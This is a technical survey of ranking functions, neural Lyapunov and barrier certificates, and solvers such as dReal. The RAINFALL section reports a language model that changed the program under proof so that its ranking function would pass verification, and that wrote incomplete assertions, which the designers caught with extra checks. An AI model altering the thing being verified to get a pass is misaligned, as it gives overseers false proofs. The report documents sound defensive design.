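A single ranking function f gives each state a number such that, whenever a pass of the loop takes state s to state s′, f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′). If the numbers are whole, f can fall only finitely many times before it drops below zero, and then no further pass can start. If f can take fractional values, it has to fall by at least some fixed positive amount on each pass, because a sequence such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on falls forever without reaching zero.

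Now consider a loop in which x and y can start at any integers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts out negative, x grows at first. But y rises by one on each pass, and once it is positive, x falls until the loop ends. No linear function f = ax + by + c is a single ranking function for this loop. One pass lowers f by

f(x, y) − f(x − y, y + 1) = ay − b,

which would have to be positive for every integer y. If a is not zero, ay − b is negative for some y. If a is zero, b must be negative, and then f = by + c drops below zero when y is large, even though x may still be positive.

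A *multiphase* ranking function divides the argument into stages. It is a list of functions f₁, …, f_k, and on every pass one of them, f_i, must be active:

- f_i(s) ≥ 0 and f_i(s) > f_i(s′);
- every function earlier in the list is negative both before and after the pass.

Once f₁ becomes negative, it stays negative, so it is active for only finitely many passes. Then f₂ becomes active, and so on to the end of the list. A later function may increase while an earlier one is active.

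The pair (−y, x) meets these conditions for the loop above. While y ≤ 0, −y is at least zero and falls by one on each pass. Once y is positive, −y is negative for good, and each pass lowers x by y. A run from x = 5, y = −2 takes seven passes:

| Start of pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −y | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| x | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

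The function −y is active in the first three passes and x in the other four.

A *lexicographic* ranking function is also a list. All its functions must be at least zero whenever a pass starts, and the first one that changes must fall. Later ones may rise, as the minutes on a countdown clock jump from 0 to 59 when the hours fall from 2 to 1. This suits nested loops, where the inner loop starts again each time the outer one advances. For the loop above, the first function can be 1 − y while y ≤ 0 and 0 afterwards, and the second can be x. The 1 is necessary because if the first function used −y instead of 1 − y, neither function would change during the pass that starts at y = 0. The first would be 0 before and after that pass, and x would stay the same.

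A single function can still work if it is not linear. Medley and Manolios (2026) give a quadratic one in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* for a nearly identical loop in which y has the opposite sign. Adapted to the loop here, their function is 2x + (y − 1)². One pass changes its value to 2(x − y) + y², which is exactly 1 less.

### Four slots and three checks

Li, Hu and colleagues built RAINFALL, a system that turns the search for a ranking function into a code-completion task. It marks four slots in a C program, and a language model fills them. With the correct answer for the loop above, the result looks like this in simplified notation:

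```
declare old1, old2; new1 = -y; new2 = x      # slot 1
while x > 0:
    old1 = new1; old2 = new2                 # slot 2
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
    new1 = -y; new2 = x                      # slot 3
    assert (old1 >= 0 and old1 > new1)       # slot 4
        or (old1 < 0 and new1 < 0
            and old2 >= 0 and old2 > new2)
    assert new2 >= 0 or not (x > 0)
```

The extra variables record the ranking function's values before and after each pass, and the assertions encode the conditions for a two-phase function. UAutomizer can then check them like any other assertions.

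Li, Hu and colleagues show three wrong answers for this loop, and a different check catches each one.

In one answer, the model proposed the single ranking function x but also changed the line x = x − y to x = x − 1. That ranking function is valid for the altered loop, so UAutomizer would accept it. RAINFALL therefore strips out the model's additions and compares the syntax of what remains with that of the original program. It also rejects any expression in the slots that calls a function or changes one of the program's own variables.

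Another answer gave (−y, x), which is correct, but its assertions did not require x to decrease in the second phase. The same assertions would pass for a loop that adds y to x whenever y is positive, and that loop can run forever. RAINFALL compares the assertions with the full set of conditions for each kind of ranking function and rejects them if any are missing.

The third answer proposed (−y, x − 2), with complete assertions and an unchanged program, so only UAutomizer could find the error. It returned a counterexample, the iteration from (x, y) = (1, 1) to (0, 2). Both functions equal −1 at the start of this iteration, so neither can be active, but the iteration still runs because x > 0. The mistake is small, since x − 2 decreases whenever x does and would work with a lower bound of −1 instead of 0. Given this counterexample, the model proposed (−y, x), which passed all three checks.

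On a suite of 170 programs, the three checks found 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively, so two thirds of the errors were incomplete code or assertions. A system that sent the model's assertions straight to the verifier could have accepted some of these answers without a valid proof.

In a simpler design, the model would supply only the functions and their kind, and ordinary software would write the assertions. This would prevent the first two kinds of error. Li, Hu and colleagues also tested this design, which proved 326 programs in their full comparison, against 333 for RAINFALL. The simpler design led by 312 to 302 after one query, but RAINFALL overtook it on the third. The slots therefore added little and required two extra checks.

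### Results on 358 programs

The full comparison used two suites with 358 terminating C programs in total, some of which appear in both. Each system had 30 minutes per program, and those that used a language model could query it at most six times. RAINFALL and Loopy both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Source of the termination argument | Programs proved | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
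| RAINFALL | language model with feedback | 333 | 57 s |
| Loopy | language model without feedback | 314 | 201 s |
| PROTON 2.1 | bounded model checking, then a small language model | 311 | 139 s |
| UAutomizer | no machine learning | 283 | 8 s |
| AProVE | no machine learning | 282 | 21 s |

Loopy, the system from the section on language models, needs a ranking function and supporting invariants to prove that a loop terminates (Kamath et al., 2024, *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*).

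RAINFALL uses UAutomizer as its checker and is also compared against it. RAINFALL's guesses therefore let UAutomizer prove termination for at least 50 programs that it could not prove alone, although UAutomizer alone was much faster on the programs it could prove.

PROTON 2.1 won the termination category of SV-COMP in 2026. It includes a language model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned to write ranking functions. By itself, this model proved termination for only 15 of the 358 programs, and PROTON could prove all 15 without it. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved termination for 346 programs.

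Most of RAINFALL's successes came early, with 302 on the first query and a total of 321 by the second. On the 170-program suite, feedback raised the total from 145 to 161. Telling the model only that its answer had failed, without the reason, still raised the total to 155, so more than half of the gain came from trying again. The choice of model mattered more than the details of the feedback. Using GPT-5.5 raised the total on this suite to 163, while using Qwen-Plus lowered it to 138, below the 150 that Loopy reached with DeepSeek.

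RAINFALL left nine of the 170 programs unproved, three of them because of the checker. The model had found valid ranking functions for those three, but UAutomizer could not verify them within its 60-second limit. It verified them when Li, Hu and colleagues allowed ten minutes.

All these proofs assume that integers never overflow, and whether a loop ends can depend on this assumption. In the loop "while i ≤ n: i = i + 1", the function n − i is at least zero at the start of each pass and falls by one with each pass, so the loop ends. But if n is the largest integer the machine can store and larger results wrap around, i goes from n to the smallest integer and the loop never ends.

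### Guessing a bound, or one loop at a time

In *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, Gong, Huang and He (2026) present LIFT, which prompts the model for an upper bound on the number of passes instead of a ranking function. They argue that models often make small errors in the expressions they write, and that a single error can ruin a ranking function, as with x − 2 above. A bound leaves more room for error. If y starts at n in the running example, the loop makes n/5 passes, rounded up, but n and 10n are also correct bounds.

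If a loop makes at most B passes, and c counts the passes so far, then B − c is a ranking function. But proving that c never exceeds B usually requires an invariant that connects c to the other variables, such as y = n − 5c. Guessing a looser bound B therefore doesn't remove the need for an exact invariant, which the checker may have to find.

LIFT proved that 152 of 171 programs terminate in its designers' tests. Li, Hu and colleagues removed one program that does not terminate and reran LIFT on the other 170 with DeepSeek and their own limits. LIFT proved termination for 140 of them and RAINFALL for 161, so language models can write working ranking functions. LIFT and Loopy together handled eight of the nine programs that RAINFALL could not, which is a good reason to try more than one kind of certificate.

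Medley and Manolios built a system that refines a language model's ranking functions using feedback from ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. The model proposes a ranking function, and ACL2s tries to prove that the function's value decreases with every recursive call. If the proof fails, ACL2s looks for a counterexample to send back to the model. Giving the model feedback on only its latest attempt worked better than giving it a full history of attempts and errors. This system came before RAINFALL, which Li, Hu and colleagues describe as the first to refine a language model's ranking functions using a verifier's feedback.

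One of the hardest problems in their collection, written here as a loop over positive whole numbers, is

```
while a < b:
    a = 3 * a
    b = 2 * b
```

Both variables grow, but each pass multiplies the ratio b/a by ⅔. The ratio is above 1 whenever a pass starts, so each pass lowers it by more than ⅓. In two of 20 attempts, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tripled the ratio and rounded down, which gives a whole number that falls by at least 1 on each pass.

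Because solutions to known problems may be in a model's training data, Medley and Manolios also made new problems by joining pairs of functions. In their main test set, a flag determines which of the two original functions the combined function follows. The sum of the two original ranking functions is a ranking function for the combination. Yet gpt-oss-120b often failed on combinations of functions it could handle separately, and explaining the construction in the prompt made little difference.

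ACL2s can automatically split a function into its separate loops. When it did this and the model supplied a ranking function for each loop, the combined system solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone.

### Neural networks as ranking functions

In the systems above, a network writes a formula. A network can also be the ranking function itself. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, illustrate this with a loop that has two ways to continue:

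```
while x < y or x < z:
    x = x + 1
```

No linear function works here. For example, y − x falls on every pass but may be far below zero while x is still less than z. The function max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) works. It is never negative, and it falls by at least 1 on every pass, because at least one of its terms starts the pass positive and falls by 1, while the other falls or stays at zero. This function is also a small neural network, because a ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs max(v, 0) for a weighted sum v of its inputs.

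Their system, νTerm, builds networks whose output cannot be negative, so training only has to make the output fall. It runs the program on random inputs and records each state o at the loop head together with the next one, o′. Training then reduces the average of the penalty

max(f(o′) − f(o) + δ, 0),

where δ is the required decrease. The penalty is zero exactly when f falls by at least δ. Suppose δ is 1 and a pass leads from (x, y, z) = (5, −3, 10) to (6, −3, 10). A network that computes only max(y − x, 0) outputs 0 both times and has a penalty of 1. The full function falls from 5 to 4 and has no penalty.

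The solver Z3 then checks the trained network on every possible pass. If the check fails, νTerm gives no verdict.

With seven neurons, νTerm proved that an average of 97 of 124 Java programs terminate, compared with 102 for AProVE and 96 for UAutomizer. However, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 14 of the programs to show the method's strengths, such as handling loops whose guards contain "or" or products of variables. On those, νTerm proved 13, AProVE three and UAutomizer one. On the 110 existing programs, νTerm proved 84, fewer than AProVE's 98 and UAutomizer's 95.

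Some of νTerm's failures occur because it learns only from runs. A loop that rarely makes more than one pass provides little data. In another case, two variables i and j are equal whenever execution reaches the loop head, and the loop continues while i < 100. The network may learn 100 − j, which is correct in every real run. But the proof also requires the invariant i = j, because without it the solver finds unreachable states from which 100 − j rises. Termination proofs therefore often also depend on invariants.

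For programs that make random choices, Abate describes related certificates called *ranking supermartingales*. Their value needs to fall only on average, and they prove that the program ends with probability one.

### Hardware that should never stop

A circuit is meant to run forever, so its designers need to prove that it keeps making progress. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again. Part of what must be proved is that the buffer becomes full infinitely often.

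To prove such a claim, standard software first builds a *Büchi automaton*, a small state machine used to detect violations. Some of its states are marked, and a run of the circuit violates the claim exactly when the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often during that run. The ranking function takes the states of both the circuit and the automaton as input. It must never rise, and it must fall on every clock cycle that starts in a marked state. Since it can fall only finitely often, no run can violate the claim.

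For the buffer, a violation would mean that after some moment, the buffer is never full. The automaton can enter a marked state, which represents the guess that this moment has come, and can stay there only while the buffer is not full. In that state, the ranking function can be the number of cycles until the buffer is next full, plus one. It is 14 one cycle after the buffer starts to empty, 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it is full. The jump from 1 back to 14 does not invalidate the proof, because the automaton cannot continue from the marked state when the buffer is full.

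Giacobbe and colleagues train a network with two small hidden layers on random runs, then convert its weights to whole numbers. The solver checks this converted network, so rounding errors cannot lead to a false proof. It checks a single clock cycle starting from any state. Only four of the 194 tasks needed retraining on counterexamples.

The system completed 180 of these tasks within five hours each. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and nuXmv, a leading academic tool, completed 117. The tasks are variants of only ten common designs, and the system failed on every variant of one design, a VGA display circuit, because training got stuck before the penalty reached zero.

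In 2025, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, extended the method to claims that also need an invariant. They use one network V for both purposes, with a threshold κ:

- every starting state has V ≤ κ;
- from any state with V ≤ κ, V does not rise, and it falls if the automaton's state is marked.

The states with V ≤ κ then form an inductive invariant, because V never rises above κ on a run that starts in this set. States outside this set can behave in any way.

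The newer system also replaces gradual training with a constraint solver, which looks for whole-number weights that fit all the counterexamples so far. If none exist, the network grows. This is the CEGIS loop again, starting with no data. Linear functions alone completed 48% of the 634 tasks, and the full method completed 87%.

| Type of claim | Tasks | New system | nuXmv | 2024 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
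| something bad never happens | 206 | 190 | 206 | not applicable |
| something good keeps happening or eventually happens | 219 | 192 | 180 | 172 |
| both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | not applicable |

Learning therefore helped where the proof needed a ranking function, but not where an invariant was enough. The comparison leaves out the commercial tool that came closest in 2024. The new system completed all ten progress tasks for the VGA circuit but none of the 16 for another design, where the 2024 system had completed 15.

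## Training neural Lyapunov and barrier functions

A loop changes its state one pass at a time, so we can compare a certificate's value before and after each pass. A pendulum moves continuously and has no next state, so the conditions on Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates use their rate of change instead.

### The conditions

The law of motion is an equation dx/dt = f(x), where x is a list of n numbers describing the state and f gives the speed at which each of them changes. An *equilibrium* is a state where f is zero, and by convention it sits at the origin. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a domain around the origin if

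- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the domain;
- dV/dt < 0 at every other state in the domain.

The rate dV/dt is the *Lie derivative* of V:

dV/dt = ∂V/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂V/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

Each term in the sum multiplies the slope of V in one direction by the speed of the state in that direction. Evaluating the sum at a single state doesn't require solving the equation of motion, much as the preservation check involves only a single pass through the loop.

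A barrier certificate B must be at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and dB/dt must be negative wherever B = 0. No trajectory can then go from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to rise through 0, where it is falling.

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, required only that dB/dt ≤ 0 where B = 0, which does not guarantee safety. Suppose a system starts at x = −1 and moves with dx/dt = 1, and the states x ≥ 1 are unsafe. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe set. Its derivative along the system's motion, dB/dt = 3x², is zero at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. So B passes all three checks, yet the system becomes unsafe after two units of time. The fault is in the proof rule, so even a perfect solver would accept this certificate.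 B fails the strict condition, dB/dt < 0 where B = 0, which Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*.

### From conditions to penalties

To train a network as a certificate, the learner samples states and adds up a penalty for each violated condition. The Lyapunov penalties below come from *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), and the barrier penalties come from Zhao and colleagues. The small margin ε can differ from row to row.

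| Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| V(0) = 0 | V(0)² |
| V > 0 elsewhere | max(0, −V) |
| dV/dt < 0 elsewhere | max(0, dV/dt) |
| B ≤ 0 at starting states | max(0, B + ε) |
| B > 0 at unsafe states | max(0, ε − B) |
| dB/dt < 0 where B = 0 | max(0, dB/dt + ε), at samples where B is near 0 |

Chang and colleagues call the average of the Lyapunov penalties the *Lyapunov risk*. A true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero, but so does the useless function that is zero everywhere. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, avoid this by adding margins, so their penalties are zero only when V is at least ε‖x‖² and dV/dt is at most −ε‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin.

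The last row of the table uses a band around B = 0 because a random sample almost never lands exactly on the zero level. Peruffo and colleagues found that training could remove the penalty without improving the certificate, by producing a function for which no sample fell inside the band. They therefore changed this part of the loss to reward samples that lie in the band and have a negative Lie derivative.

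The Lie derivative can be computed from a single state, so training requires no simulated runs, unlike training for the termination prover νTerm. Zhao and colleagues trained a barrier network with ten hidden neurons for a car that steers along a straight line. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and must never drift more than 5 units away or point more than 90 degrees off course. The training data for the car's whole domain was a grid of 65,536 states.

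### Learner and falsifier

Low penalties at sampled states don't prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold at the states in between, so Chang and colleagues use a CEGIS loop. The *learner* adjusts the network to reduce the Lyapunov risk, and the *falsifier*, an SMT solver for real-valued functions, searches the whole domain for a state that violates a condition.

The counterexamples are simpler than those in ICE learning. When the decrease condition fails, the counterexample is a single unlabeled state instead of a pair, and the learner only has to reduce the penalty at that state.

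The learner also trains the controller, because f depends on it. In the system dx/dt = x + u, for example, the state moves away from the origin if the control input u is zero. With u = −kx and V = x², the Lie derivative is 2(1 − k)x², so training can remove the penalty by raising k above 1. Training from random initial controllers rarely produced good ones, so Chang and colleagues started from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller designed for a linear approximation of the system near its equilibrium.

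They tested the method on four systems, including an inverted pendulum and a two-link balancing robot. Learning took about 40 times as long as falsification for the pendulum and 13 times as long for the robot. They report regions of guaranteed stability 300% to 600% larger than those LQR gave. But for the robot and a hovering fan, they slightly relaxed the conditions at the end to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so those two results are weaker than a proof of the original conditions.

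### When no retraining can help

Consider the system dx/dt = −x + x³ on the domain from −1.5 to 1.5, with the candidate V = x². Its Lie derivative is

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴.

At the samples x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, dV/dt is −0.375, so the penalty is zero. The falsifier then finds x = 1.2, where dV/dt is about 1.27. The learner can add this state and retrain, but it will never succeed, because the system stands still at x = 1 and the Lie derivative of every function is therefore zero there. Beyond 1 the state moves away from the origin, at a speed of about 0.53 when x = 1.2. Stability fails, but the loop only produces one counterexample after another, as it might with a badly trained network.

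Shrinking the domain fixes this. The same V passes between −0.9 and 0.9 because dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²) is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1.

The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Here it is the interval between −1 and 1. In general, passing the check on a domain does not prove that the whole domain belongs to this region. Take the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1, with

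dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y, V = x² + 9y².

The Lie derivative is −2(x − 2y)² − 10y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But at the corner (1, 1), dx/dt is 3, so a trajectory starting there leaves the square immediately while V is falling. The solver has checked nothing outside the square, and if the dynamics were different there, the trajectory might never return.

The proven region therefore has to be a *level set* (all states where V is below some threshold) that lies inside the checked domain. In this example, the states with V < 1 all lie inside the square. A trajectory that starts among them cannot leave, because V would first have to rise to 1. It stays where the conditions hold, so V keeps falling towards zero. In loop terms, V < 1 is an inductive invariant.

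A system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the edge of the domain. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) therefore sets the threshold below the smallest value of V in a surrounding zone that contains every state the system could jump to.

### FOSSIL

FOSSIL is a software package that runs the same loop for many kinds of certificate. The user writes a short file giving the equations, the domain, the type of certificate, the shape of the network and the solver. The first version could prove stability and safety. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added controller training and support for combined goals, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe area. It can also prove that a user-chosen set of starting states lies in the region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function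 shows only that some such region exists, and it may be tiny.

The shape of the network limits which certificates FOSSIL can find. The sample file in the *Fossil 2.0* paper specifies a quadratic V for this system:

dx/dt = y − x³, dy/dt = −x.

The obvious candidate, x² + y², has the Lie derivative −2x⁴, which is zero instead of negative wherever x = 0. The equilibrium is stable, but no other quadratic function meets the strict condition either. Subtracting ½xy³ from x² + y² gives a function that meets all the conditions on the sample file's domain, a disc of radius 1, but a quadratic network cannot represent that function.

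FOSSIL also modifies what the learner and the solver send each other. Training often produces coefficients as small as 10⁻⁸, which slow the solver, so FOSSIL rounds them before the check. The solver checks the rounded function, so rounding cannot lead to a false certificate. After a failed check, FOSSIL adds random points around the counterexample, since nearby states probably violate the condition too. It also follows the gradient from the counterexample to find worse violations.

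In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) test FOSSIL 2.0 on 25 problems, running each ten times from different random weights. The tool solved 17 of them in every run and the hardest in half the runs. It solved one barrier problem every time, in 14 seconds on average, whereas the first version had solved it in half its runs and averaged 102 seconds. Of the 25 systems, 24 had two or three state variables. The other had eight, and FOSSIL 2.0 solved it in seven runs. Edwards and colleagues expect the solver, not the training, to be the obstacle for larger systems.

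### Networks that are positive by construction

A network's design can guarantee some of the conditions before training starts. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a design called a PLNet, which computes

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖².

V(x) is zero at the origin whatever the network G is. G's layers guarantee that its outputs for two states are at least μ times as far apart as the states themselves, for a fixed μ > 0. V(x) is therefore at least ½μ²‖x‖², so it is positive everywhere else. Training and checking only have to deal with the decrease condition.

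On an inverted pendulum, the PLNet passed the first check in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds of training and checking on average. Three other designs with guaranteed positivity needed 5.3 to 9.4 rounds, so positivity alone does not explain the difference. The PLNet also has a guaranteed upper bound on V, which keeps its level sets from becoming too elongated.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli then enlarged the checked domain ring by ring, without retraining, until a check failed. The certified region for the pendulum had an average area of 821 with the PLNet and 324 with a quadratic function. For a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function did better despite being less flexible, with 56 against the PLNet's 24.

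### Searching for violations before the exact check

An exact check takes a lot of computation, and early candidates usually have violations that a simple search can find. Hu and colleagues therefore call the solver only when simpler searches find nothing. One of these searches, *projected gradient descent*, keeps the network fixed and moves a sampled state in a direction that increases the violation. If a step leaves the domain, the search moves the state back to the nearest point inside.

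For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², a search that climbs dV/dt from x = 0.8 in steps of 0.04 finds a violation within six steps. From x = 0.5, the search moves towards the origin, where dV/dt has a local peak of zero, and misses the violation beyond x = 1. Starting from many states makes a miss less likely, but only the exact check can rule it out. Hu and colleagues also use a particle swarm, which needs no gradients.

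Hu and colleagues applied the method to a chaotic system with three variables and to a magnet that levitates an iron ball. The solver could not handle states very close to the equilibrium, where V and dV/dt both approach zero, so they analysed states within a small radius of it separately, using a linear approximation. This works if the radius is below a threshold that depends on how sharply the system curves. They estimated the curvature from sampled points, so this step is not a full proof. The magnet, with a radius of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.062, has less room for error than the chaotic system, with a radius of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.83.

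### Random disturbances

The ranking supermartingales used for programs that make random choices also suit systems disturbed by wind or sensor noise. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, train a network V that is never negative and whose expected value falls by at least ε per step outside a target region. From a starting state x₀, the system then reaches the target in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. They calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the expected value, because sampling disturbances would give only a statistical estimate. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, also bound the risk of entering an unsafe state before reaching the target. Proving a success probability of at least ρ requires V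 to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at unsafe states. If the system became unsafe with a probability above 1 − ρ, the average of V would exceed 1, which is impossible because it starts at 1 or less and never rises. For ρ = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million, and checking such a steep function requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this change and tighter bounds on the network's steepness, they verified systems at that probability.

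## Checking a candidate over the real numbers

The training loop for a neural certificate ends with an exact check, in which a solver must prove that no state in a continuous region violates the certificate's conditions. Lyapunov and barrier conditions multiply the certificate's gradient by the system's rate of change, so they nearly always contain products of variables, and often sines or exponentials as well.

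Products alone leave the problem decidable over the real numbers, although they make it undecidable over the integers. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) cites Tarski's theorem that an algorithm can decide every statement built from real numbers, addition, multiplication, comparison and logical connectives, including "for every" and "there exists". In the worst case, however, the running time of general methods grows at least doubly exponentially, like 2^(2^n), which is 256 for n = 3 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6.

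Adding the sine function, which appears even in the equation of a pendulum, makes the problem undecidable. Since sin x is zero exactly when x is an integer multiple of π, a formula with sine can single out the integers and so express the undecidable problems about them.

### Loosening the question

Gao and colleagues get around this by changing the question. The user chooses a small tolerance δ > 0, and the solver loosens every comparison by that amount, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ and f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ. A *δ-complete* solver must then return one of two answers:

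- *unsat*: no values satisfy the original formula;
- *delta-sat*: some values satisfy the loosened formula.

When both are true, the solver may return either. It therefore never has to distinguish zero from a very small number, which numerical calculation often cannot do.

A companion paper, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), proves that an algorithm can always answer this question if every variable has a bounded range. For the formula f = 0, the algorithm lays a grid over the domain, fine enough that every point has a nearby grid point where the value of f differs by less than δ/4. It then calculates f at each grid point with an error below δ/8.

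If one of the results is smaller than δ/2 in absolute value, then |f| is below 5δ/8 at that point, so *delta-sat* is correct. If none is, |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 everywhere, so f = 0 has no solution and *unsat* is correct. Gao and colleagues show that the general problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounded ranges or the tolerance is dropped.

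### Pruning and splitting

A grid would have far too many points in practice. dReal, an open-source solver based on this theory, works with boxes instead, meaning one interval for each variable. *Interval arithmetic* takes a box and calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain every value of a function on it. The solver repeats three steps:

1. Prune the box, cutting away parts that cannot contain a solution. For x = y² with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can cut y down to the range from 0 to 2, since a larger y would make y² greater than 4.
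2. If nothing is left, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, split the box in two and continue with each half. If the box is already too small to split, return *delta-sat*.

If the solver discards every box, it returns *unsat*. The system dx/dt = −x + x³ from the previous section shows how this works. With V = x², the Lie derivative is −2x² + 2x⁴, and the solver has to rule out a value of zero or more for x between 0.1 and 0.9. On the whole interval, the first term is at most −0.02 and the second at most 1.3122, so the sum could be as high as 1.2922 as far as the solver can tell. Repeated halving leads to six pieces:

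| Range of x | −2x² is at most | 2x⁴ is at most | dV/dt is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.0162 | −0.0038 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.125 | −0.055 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.4802 | −0.0198 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.98 | 0.8192 | −0.1608 |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −1.28 | 1.044 | −0.236 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −1.445 | 1.3122 | −0.1328 |

All six bounds are negative, so six calculations prove that the function is negative at every real number from 0.1 to 0.9. The interval had to be split only because interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately, as if x could be small in one and large in the other. If the user writes the same function as −2x²(1 − x²), one calculation is enough for the whole interval, with a bound of −0.0038.

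An *unsat* answer proves the exact obligation, whatever the tolerance, because the discarded boxes cover the whole domain and the solver discards a box only if it contains no solution of the original formula. This assumes that rounding errors only widen the solver's intervals. The tolerance only determines when the solver stops trying to discard a box, so *delta-sat* means that it found a tiny box it could not discard, which may or may not contain a solution of the original formula.

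### The gap at the origin

For some correct certificates, the solver can only return *delta-sat*. One example is the system dx/dt = −x³ with V = x². The Lie derivative is 2x · (−x³) = −2x⁴, which is negative everywhere except at 0, so V is a Lyapunov function. With δ = 0.001, the solver searches for a state where −2x⁴ ≥ −0.001, and every x with |x| up to about 0.15 qualifies. It may return x = 0.1, even though dV/dt there is −0.0002, which is negative as required.

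The solver would also return *delta-sat* for a real violation. Evaluating the exact formula at the returned state can confirm a violation, but at x = 0.1 it shows only that this one state does not violate the condition.

Lowering the tolerance δ shrinks the doubtful region slowly. The region's radius is the fourth root of δ/2, so a radius ten times smaller requires a tolerance 10,000 times smaller, and no positive tolerance eliminates the region.

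Gao and colleagues argue that *delta-sat* is still a useful warning, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. Their argument partly holds even here. A constant push of 0.001 changes the equation to dx/dt = 0.001 − x³ and moves the resting point from 0 to 0.1. Convergence to exactly 0 is therefore fragile, though the system still converges to a small region around 0.

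The usual remedy is to cut a small ball around the origin out of the checked domain. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, did this for a pendulum with friction, whose angle x₁ and speed x₂ follow

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂.

They imposed the Lyapunov conditions only at distances between 0.1 and 1 from the origin. An extended version of dReal searched for the coefficients of V as well as for violations, and after 44 seconds it found

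V = 35.6870x₁² + 40.6843x₁x₂ + 84.3906x₂².

When such a search succeeds, the result is only *delta-sat*, which guarantees the loosened conditions rather than the exact ones. But Kong and colleagues required a margin of 0.5 in each condition, well above the tolerance of 0.05, so the loosened conditions imply the exact ones.

A check with the ball cut out proves that every trajectory starting in a level set inside the domain reaches the ball. Outside the ball, dV/dt is below −m for some fixed m > 0, so if a trajectory started at V = V₀ and stayed outside for longer than V₀/m, V would become negative, which is impossible. The trajectory may leave the ball again, but V falls whenever it is outside, so V cannot rise above its highest value on the ball. For the pendulum, this keeps the state within about 0.18 of the origin once it has reached the ball.

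The check does not prove that trajectories converge to the origin. With V = x², the system dx/dt = 0.0001x − x³ also passes for all |x| above 0.15, but its origin repels nearby states, and trajectories settle at 0.01 or −0.01.

A linear approximation near the origin, like the one Hu and colleagues used, can close the gap. For the pendulum, replacing sin x₁ with x₁ turns dV/dt into

−40.68x₁² − 138.09x₁x₂ − 128.10x₂²,

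which is at most −2.67r² at a distance r from the origin. Since sin x₁ differs from x₁ by at most |x₁|³/6, the replacement changes dV/dt by at most 28.9r⁴. The first quantity outweighs the second whenever r is below 0.3, so dV/dt is negative at every state in the missing ball except the origin itself. Together with the solver's check, this proves convergence.

The same approximation does not help with dx/dt = −x³, because the linear part of −x³ is zero. One can instead divide dV/dt by x⁴, which gives −2, a value well below zero even next to the origin.

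Doubtful states also disrupt the search for a certificate, because a learner that receives x = 0.1 as a counterexample has nothing to correct. Kong and colleagues therefore ask for a violation of at least ε and solve that query with a tolerance smaller than ε, so every state the solver returns is a real violation. But *unsat* then proves only that no violation is as large as ε.

### Linear bounds for smooth networks

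Large networks are also hard to check because interval bounds get looser with every layer, so the solver has to split more boxes. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) timed dReal on barrier networks for a polynomial system with two state variables. dReal took 1.27 seconds with 32 neurons in one hidden layer, but did not finish within three hours with 64. Z3, which can solve polynomial problems exactly, did not finish within three hours even with 20 neurons.

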